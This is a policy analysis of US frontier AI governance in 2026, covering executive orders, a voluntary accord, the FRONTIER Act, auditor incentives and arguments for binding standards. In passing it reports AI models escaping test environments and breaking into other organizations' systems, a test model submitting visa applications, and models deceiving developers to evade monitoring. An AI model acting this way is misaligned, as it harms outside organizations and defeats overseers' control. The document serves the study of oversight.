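It is already a crime to defraud people, break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, with or without AI, and agencies already regulate medical devices and banks. Thierer quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. Supporters of a light touch therefore argue that Congress should punish harm when it happens and fill gaps in the law as they appear. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Kristian Stout praising the March framework for its focus on "harms rather than speculative risks".

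This argument is persuasive for ordinary harms. A fraud victim can complain, prosecutors can bring a case, and the case may deter other fraudsters. The argument is weaker for the rare, very large harms behind the debate over frontier models. A criminal conviction after an engineered epidemic would come too late. The law would have to reach the developer as well as the criminal, and a company cannot pay damages larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid the worst outcomes.

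The White House also wants to narrow some of the law this argument relies on. Its March framework would keep states from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Its Action Plan ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Thierer's version of the argument is more consistent because it leaves room for new liability rules.

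The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* replies most directly, arguing that without a statute for frontier models, the government still intervenes when officials are frightened, but does so through "ad hoc legal contortions", using export controls and other laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

### China

Cruz built his plan around outperforming China. Thierer warned Congress of an "AI Cold War" in which a patchwork of state rules would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot". R Street Institute's *Model Panic* (2026) extends the argument to open models, saying that American nervousness about releasing them gives Chinese developers an advantage. The argument holds only if the American lead is small, the rules would noticeably slow American companies, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rules would prevent.

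American companies' lead over Chinese developers is only about six months, judging by CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. A yearly audit that runs alongside ordinary work would shorten it only slightly. A six-month wait for approval could erase their lead in products on sale, although they could keep developing the model and using it internally while they waited.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the United States can regulate AI better at home without stifling competition, as they say China and European states do. Thierer would dispute the European example, because he blames heavy regulation for the weakness of Europe's technology industry. Evidence on how rules affect the speed of development would settle the disagreement. The White House's Action Plan notes that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, so some safety work should help the American side.

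### Resilience as a different reason for caution

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are also wary of relying on controls over models, but they start from a different premise. They call AI transformative, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, non-proliferation, which tries to keep dangerous abilities in a few hands, cannot be the main defence. Society will need defences that still work when an attacker has a good model. For example, water companies might make sure they can run their pumps by hand, and DNA suppliers might check who is ordering what.

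They call this resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk. They also think human and organizational change will limit AI's effects on society more than capabilities will. This view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

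GLM-5.2 supports part of this argument, since anyone can download it and it was only about four months behind in cyber ability. A rule that held back American models might therefore give defenders a few more months, which are valuable if they use the time.

The case for a light touch on AI developers still leaves room for major changes elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reform of institutions, and protecting the power grid could require heavier rules for utilities than any current bill would impose on developers. Defenders also need to know what threats are coming, which is a reason to test models and publish the results. Kapoor and colleagues plan to run their own regular tests on long, messy tasks, including AI research.

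But resilience is lagging too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity to people wanting it to be true, and stresses how much superintelligent AI could change. If AI reached that level soon, slow institutions would be more a weakness than a source of stability. So the resilience view depends on whether defences can improve as fast as the models do.

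### How positions have moved since mid-2026

The light-touch camp's biggest shock was an order from the administration it supported. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing a possible jailbreak, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut down access to both.

Chilson and Thierer condemned the order within days. They argued that every model will have flaws that need patching, and that companies will hold back new models if the government might pull one at any moment without explanation. Some opponents of Biden's rules did not object to the order. According to Masnick (2026), venture capitalists who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models cheered when Trump did it.

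Some advocates now see a statute as protection from this sort of improvisation. Cato's scholar welcomed the Obernolte–Trahan draft in June as a sign that Congress had recognized the problem with "impermanent White House executive orders". In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato commentary on Cantwell's framework, said that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrode state laws.

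Supporters of a light touch still oppose strict control. In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), published in September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence. But after the November election, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw an opening for a light law that "addresses core concerns", because anything heavier would have to survive Trump's veto.

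## The voluntary system now in place

Any new federal law would build on or replace a system that the Trump administration set up between June and December 2026. The system consists of an executive order, a testing framework that the White House did not make public, and a short pledge that six companies signed.

### The June order

Executive Order 14409 is mostly about defending computer networks. One section directs agencies to secure federal systems and help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get good security tools, including the most capable AI models. Section 3, on frontier models, is similarly meant to give network defenders access to new models that are very good at hacking before attackers have them.

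Section 3 gave officials 60 days to build the classified benchmark of cyber skill and choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work. They had to consult NIST and several other agencies, but the Federal Register text doesn't list NIST among those the NSA's director consults about the threshold. Read strictly, that text lets the director decide where the threshold lies. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads it as also letting the director decide whether each model is covered, and calls the NSA the gatekeeper.

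Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose which partners get this early access.

The 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, not its release to the public. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order sets no length for the period when only the partners have the model.

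Section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the clause applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue based on section 3(c) alone.

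Trump was due to sign a similar order in May. According to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026), he postponed the ceremony because he had concerns about the policy, then signed the June order less than two weeks later. The June order contains nothing like the "green light" rule that Politico had reported in May, and section 3(c) reads like a deliberate rejection of one. The plan therefore seems to have softened, although the rule was an idea under discussion and may not have been in the draft Trump was due to sign.

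### The August framework

The framework was due on 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the administration had met the deadline and was discussing next steps. The tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems, and developers can decline them. The announcement came a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

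The White House did not publish the framework when it was finished. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish it. Its 28 signatories were an unusual mix, from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to the R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity on the free-market right. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

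Their most practical complaint was about competition, because a small laboratory or an open-source developer cannot prepare for the framework if only the largest companies have seen it. The groups also pointed out that Congress was trying to write rules for frontier models without access to the administration's own.

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still described the criteria for trusted partners as neither public nor explicit, so the White House had apparently not published the framework by then.

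### The September accord

The order covers the government's tests of models' hacking ability. The September accord, whose formal titles are the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, deals with how companies supervise themselves. It also covers more kinds of risk than the order, including biological threats, chemical threats, and alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

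*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. First, the company sets up controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the problems they reveal are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all three and ensures that the company acts on them. Large banks organize their risk controls in much the same way.

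Incidents during testing clearly prompted the promise about hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Elon Musk signed for xAI, although the White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead. Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop large models, did not sign. A company can join one part of the voluntary system without joining another. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, while Meta and Nvidia were not on Axios's May list of companies with such agreements.

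The people involved disagree about how much the accord settles. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated it as "mission accomplished", as Basu (2026) puts it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Cato's Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was fairly pleased with the accord as a move towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier models unanswered.

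### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

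Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027, a few weeks after Democrats take over Congress. The force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, on biosecurity and dual-use applications, and on "model control and accountability".

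The Super Intelligence Force has not led to new rules so far. Its first meeting did not discuss any, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg and repeated in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they had no new legal penalty to back this up.

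The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December the White House published the following deadlines, listed by Stan, which the six companies had accepted.

| Part of the accord | What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
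| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Somewhat oddly, a company must hire its auditor by the end of December but has another month to settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will check. The promise on the board committee is weaker than the others because a company only has to aim to hold the meeting.

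### What the auditors will check

The accord does not define who is qualified to audit a frontier developer, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Desai's firm sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the problem is real. A firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then approve them as the independent auditor. Or it could agree to examine only cybersecurity, and customers might take its favourable report as approval of the whole model.

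It is unclear which profession the auditors should come from. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while accountants and security auditors know how to test whether a company's controls work and whether the evidence supports its managers' claims. Desai thinks that the job needs both and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

The criteria are just as unsettled. The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can write its own, and an auditor could end up checking a developer against rules the developer chose. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices. Auditors could also borrow from existing schemes, such as a new service Desai mentions from the accountants' association AICPA and a body called AIUC. The service combines a conventional examination of a company's controls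 with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A scheme for agents would need much more work before it covered the training of a frontier model.

The auditors have no deadline. In Mascellino's account of the accord, they report to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends their findings to the government or the public. Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing the accord. A company that advertised an audit it never had could violate ordinary laws against deceiving customers, but a company could quietly hire a weak auditor, or ignore a good one, without breaking its promise as written.

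### One model, from training to release

Suppose one of the six signatories has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and wants to start selling it at the end of March 2027.

In January, with training nearly done, the company can ask the government whether the model is covered, but it doesn't have to. If it doesn't ask, the order gives officials no right to see the model. But the threshold is classified, so asking may be the only way for the company to find out whether the model is covered. If the model scores below the threshold on the NSA's tests, the company can skip the rest of the process.

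This one scores above it. The company plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 March, so the government's access can begin on 30 January at the earliest. The two sides must first agree on terms. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property but does not spell them out. The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-team results, and warns that sensitive details stored in federal systems could attract attackers.

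During February, government testers use the model to try to attack computer systems. Meanwhile, the company can keep running its own safety tests and fixing bugs, so the 30 days need not delay the release. CAISI may also be testing the model under its separate agreement, including for risks other than hacking.

On 1 March the company gives the model to partners it has chosen with the government, perhaps a bank, a power company and a few security firms. They use it to find and patch holes in their own software. The order does not specify how long this should last. In this example the company allows four weeks, then releases the model to everyone on 29 March without needing any official's approval.

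Suppose instead that, in mid-February, the testers find that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. They can tell the company, which can delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead anyway. To stop the release, officials would need authority under another law.

The accord adds some checks inside the company. By March the company should have a monitoring team, minimum standards and an auditor under contract, and its board committee may have met. But the auditor might not have finished, and a critical report would block the release only if the company had decided that it should.

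### Whether companies need consent in practice

The order does not give anyone the power to block or limit public access to models. But the groups that wrote to Trump in September thought the government's early access to models gave it "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public", according to the letter that ARI published.

Developers still have good reasons to treat the voluntary framework as binding. Since June they have known that the Commerce Department can restrict a model by another route, and showing officials the next model early is an easy step that may lower that risk. Before the framework existed, Ropes & Gray predicted that the scheme could "harden into de facto compliance expectations" and that companies staying out of it might face informal pressure. Because of its timing, that prediction is not evidence of how companies behave now.

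Good evidence would be a case in which a developer wanted to release a finished model but held it back until an official agreed. A developer that waits 30 days for a review hasn't necessarily done this, because it may have chosen to wait and may be prepared to release the model over the testers' objections. The two cases would look much the same to outsiders, particularly while the framework is secret and no company has to announce that it took part.

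It is not established that releases now wait for the government's consent. This is plausible for models with strong cyber skills from companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. It is much less plausible for models well below the cyber threshold, because the order doesn't offer a 30-day review for them.

### The NSA as both examiner and judge

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the scheme should be voluntary and that the government should keep the final decision. It objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it, and that no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model be released without the 30-day review, while one set too low would lead developers to hold back models that pose no special risk.

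The federation proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, as independent assessors. These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies involved. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

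The case for leaving the NSA in charge of both tasks rests on secrecy, expertise and speed. If the tests became public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign hackers would learn which techniques worried the United States. The NSA also probably knows more about advanced hacking than any other agency. Adding a second assessor would take time, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

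The centres already have secure facilities and could review a classified benchmark without publishing it, so secrecy is a good reason not to publish the tests but a weak objection to the federation's proposal. Speed is a better objection. The federation admits that an assessor would add time and cost, though it thinks the cost manageable. Rechecking every model could take up much of the 30 days, but checking the benchmark and threshold once, before the NSA applies them, would not delay any particular model.

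A second opinion is also desirable because the NSA has a use for the models it is judging. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. This doesn't mean the NSA will judge the models badly, and the order does call for limits on how the government may use a model it receives. But each developer would want to read those limits closely.

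All of this matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer that thinks the NSA has made a mistake can decline the review. If Congress required the review, a company might have to delay a product because of a test it couldn't see or challenge, and the case for an outside check would be much stronger.

A simpler problem is that the choice of trusted partners can favor some companies over their rivals. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can repair its systems a month earlier, and a security firm can use the head start to win customers. Ropes & Gray expects that this could create tiers of companies with different access to the best models. The federation wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organization does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified and apply. The secrecy argument hardly applies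 to these criteria, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

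## The case for disclosure and outside audits

Many opponents of regulation say officials know too little about frontier models to write good rules. Supporters of disclosure mostly agree, but conclude that Congress should make developers share what they know. Developers would have to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work. The government would not write detailed technical standards or require approval before a model is released.

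Disclosure and outside audits appeal to some people who are wary of heavier rules. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, from the same think tank as Dean Ball, likes the bill because it has outside verifiers judge each company's safety plan "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law".

### What officials would learn

Developers see the failed safeguards and near misses inside their own companies. They currently decide how much to tell the public, and a company with alarming results has the most reason to keep quiet. If every large developer had to report these incidents, officials could see which problems recur across companies and which safeguards keep failing. Congress could then use that information to write stricter rules or to decide that they aren't needed.

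When the FRONTIER Act came out in July, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", she said in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a loss of control over a frontier model. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a company that shut down an escaped model within minutes might argue that it had nothing to report.

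The direct cost of publishing should be modest. Large developers already write safety plans. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) presented the sponsors' June draft as a way to extend the leading state transparency and audit laws nationwide. Under the July bill, a developer could publish its report on a new model on the day of release.

Much of what developers disclosed would stay inside the Commerce Department. Companies could redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though the department would receive the full text. Starting by January 2028, the department would give Congress an annual summary of incidents, with company names removed and figures combined. Because there are only a handful of developers, concealing their identities could require leaving out most of the useful detail. Outside researchers might therefore learn less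 than supporters of disclosure assume.

### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan have been revising the same basic plan since June. They began with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that also covered AI fraud, job training and research. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already caused trouble for Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

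Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act. The table compares the parts of the two texts that deal with frontier models.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers with over $50 million in yearly revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, with more duties for large and very large developers |
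| What developers publish | A report on each new model, plus a safety framework from large developers | Much the same, plus redacted audit reports |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside checks | A licensed verifier checks every large developer's compliance and the quality of its framework | Large developers have a yearly compliance audit; very large ones also have a licensed verifier judge their safety measures |
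| Who picks the auditor | The developer, from verifiers that CAISI has licensed | The developer; verifiers need a Commerce Department licence, but compliance auditors don't |
| What officials can do | Seek fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders to comply | The same, and also demand extra assessments and suspend or restrict a model in an emergency |

The July bill is stricter than the June draft with the biggest companies and easier on those just below them. An example would be a developer with $2 billion in revenue last year, $4 billion over three years and $6 billion in AI spending over the same three years. Under the June draft, a licensed verifier would have judged whether the developer's safety framework was good enough. Under the July bill, the developer would fall below the "very large" tier, so an auditor would check only whether it had followed its framework.

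The July bill would require developers to report incidents faster, but it also narrows what counts as an incident. The June draft included any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which, read literally, could cover every successful jailbreak. The July bill drops that phrase but adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

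Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the new version the sponsors' "strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. ARI also considered it an improvement but objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft would have protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay for those whose employers retaliated. Dropping these protections also weakens the audits, because an employee can tell an auditor which documents to ask for.

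The July bill also has a less developed plan for the office that would run the system. The June draft assigned the work to CAISI and authorized $100 million a year for three years. The July bill instead creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes it for doing so in one line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, including the rules for licensing verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan mentions no budget for the new office.

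The bill went to House committees on 23 July. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, wanted a committee vote in September and new language in the bill on keeping models contained.

### How an independent verification organization would work

To get a licence, an independent verification organization, or verifier, would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology.

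Each very large developer would then hire a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would examine models the company used internally as well as those it sold. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The company therefore couldn't keep a final report from the government, which it could do under the White House accord.

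If the report recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the plan was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a redacted version and send the under secretary its own account, including the verifier's opinion. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

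Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, favors combining one public goal with several competing verifiers, who could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. The goal is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the U.S. House text of the July bill, this means enough mitigation for an AI model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

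This goal is very hard to apply because nobody can currently estimate the probability of a disaster to within a factor of ten. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a $10 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss (the chance times the damage) is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether it passes. A very profitable model could also pass despite a risk that most people would refuse to accept, especially since the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit.

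The system would also start slowly. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first verifier with room for a client were licensed on 1 January 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until July 2029, more than two years after the law passed. That report might describe models that do not exist today.

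### Why corrective orders make the plan heavier

Under the July bill, verifiers can give advice, but outside an emergency officials have little power to make a company fix anything. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could last 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and the secretary could renew the longer order only with a fresh finding.

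Many problems a verifier finds will be less urgent than that. It might conclude that the company's protection of its model weights is too weak, even with no sign of a coming theft. The developer would have to reply on time, but it could say that it planned to change nothing. The penalties in this part of the bill are for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, report or publish, not for rejecting its recommendations. The bill does call for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but it lists them among the rules for licensing verifiers and doesn't clearly let an official order a developer to act.

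Trahan's revision of 19 November, released 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, adds corrective orders. These go further than recommendations because the developer can no longer settle the matter by explaining why it disagrees, and the government makes the final decision, as it would under binding standards.

Corrective orders would still be lighter than licensing, and they could be more precise than a general standard, since each would address a particular weakness in a particular company. But a few orders could soon work like a standard. If the government told one developer to store its weights in a certain way, its rivals would probably assume they had to do the same.

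An official who can't write a good general rule may not write a good order either, which is a difficulty for people who supported disclosure because officials knew too little to regulate. An honest report from a verifier would help by identifying the problem and suggesting a remedy. But if the verifier had reason to please the company, the official might never hear about the problem.

### When companies choose and pay their auditors

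A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never offers a bribe or complains. The verifier knows that another firm would like the contract, and that a reputation for harsh reports will not attract clients. Because there are only a few very large developers, a verifier that loses one as a client could lose much of its business.

Under the July bill, a compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay could not depend on the audit's results. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that approved inadequate safety measures, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This rule gives verifiers a strong reason to document problems in writing.

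But a fixed fee doesn't stop a verifier from worrying about next year's contract. The threat of losing a licence also works best when failures come to light often, and a verifier could be too lenient about a very unlikely disaster for years without anyone finding out. The bill also removes one form of pressure by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Firms might be reluctant to take the work without some protection, but this protection is very broad.

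Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made when decisions are made. Even an honest auditor can't easily reconstruct why a company released a model if nobody wrote down the reasons. The July bill would make companies keep audit reports and the material behind them, which is different from keeping a running record of their safety decisions.

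### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to get a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

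In the two-year trial of 473 plants, the researchers randomly put 233 into the new system and left 240 in the old one. Plants in the new system no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians went back to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

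The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent checks put the true figure at 59 per cent.

Under the old system, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant met a standard. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully where they were assigned at random and paid centrally. This suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

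Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

The researchers tested the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or accuracy payments. Copying only the central payment might therefore bring a much smaller benefit.

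### What an AI clearinghouse could borrow

The proposed evaluation clearinghouse would put an intermediary between AI developers and the people who test their models. How much this would help depends on what the clearinghouse controls. If it only kept a list of qualified testers or collected their reports, developers could still choose the testers they expected to be lenient. To resemble the Gujarat system, it would have to assign the testers, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat part of their work.

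Developers could still fund the testing through a levy based on each company's size, so that a tester would earn the same fee whether its report was good or bad and the company couldn't replace it with a friendlier one. The July bill would already let the under secretary demand an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which could provide a basis for repeat checks. Officials could do this for a random sample of findings instead of waiting until they were suspicious.

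The comparison with Gujarat is strongest on incentives, since the conflict of interest is almost identical, but much weaker on measurement. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, and a second should get a similar result. If two verifiers disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, there may be no correct reading to compare their answers with, in which case a clearinghouse couldn't pay them for accuracy in the same way.

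A second tester can check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether a safeguard blocks a known set of attacks, or whether staff without permission can reach the model weights. A clearinghouse could pay for accuracy on these questions and treat the broader verdict on risk as a professional opinion.

Random assignment would also be harder with so few companies. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a few organizations can test frontier models well, and some already work for the developers. An assigned tester might lack the right expertise or might have spent the previous year working for a competitor. The clearinghouse could exclude testers with conflicts and choose randomly among the rest, but for some specialized tests only one tester might remain.

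Finally, Gujarat's regulator could punish polluters and even close their plants, so polluters had reason to fear honest reports. AI developers would have less to fear under a law that only required disclosure, though bad publicity and lawsuits would still put some pressure on them. A clearinghouse would therefore probably do more good if officials could also issue corrective orders. It would also make those orders safer to use, because officials would be acting on reports from testers who didn't owe their jobs to the company.

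## The case for binding standards and a power to stop releases

A disclosure law leaves the developer to decide what to do about most bad test results, even when the testers are honest. Supporters of binding standards want the government to decide. On 16 September 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government and for compulsory independent audits. They also wanted states to stay free to pass stronger laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

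### Harm to people who never chose the product

A faulty ladder mostly injures the people who climb it, but a virus engineered with an AI model's help would mostly kill people who had never used the model. The developer might go bankrupt, but it would not bear most of the damage, so it has little financial reason to consider that damage when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss to society is $2 billion. The company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $200 million. A $500 million safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders more than they could expect to save.

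In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that safety rules work better than lawsuits when the people causing harm couldn't pay for it or would probably escape a suit, and worse when companies know much more about the risk than regulators do. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI. Shavell's analysis therefore supports rules against the disasters a company couldn't pay for, but only if regulators can learn enough to write good ones, and light-touch advocates doubt that they can.

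### The careful company pays for its care

Suppose two developers have equally good models ready, and both would like six more weeks of testing. If only one waits, the other signs up the customers, so each may release now even though both would prefer that both wait. A rule that binds both companies removes the reward for going first. They could agree between themselves to wait, but the agreement might break antitrust law, and either company could abandon it to win a big contract.

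In its *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act*, the Center for AI Policy argued against a 2024 bill, from Cantwell and other senators, that relied on voluntary standards. It warned that if companies could ignore best practices, some would be "tempted to cut corners and rush to release risky AI products". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring them at every company.

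Competition can also reward safety, but only the safeguards customers notice. A bank may pay more for an AI agent that doesn't break into other companies' networks, but few customers would notice whether a model could help somebody make a virus. A more serious limit is that an American rule puts companies on equal terms only if it covers them. It wouldn't slow Z.ai, whose models anyone can download.

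### What customers can't see and courts can't repair

Supporters of disclosure would deal with hidden risks by making companies reveal them. Disclosure helps customers, investors and voters, but people can't protect themselves from an epidemic by declining to buy the model that helped cause it. The coalition's signatories argued that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards.

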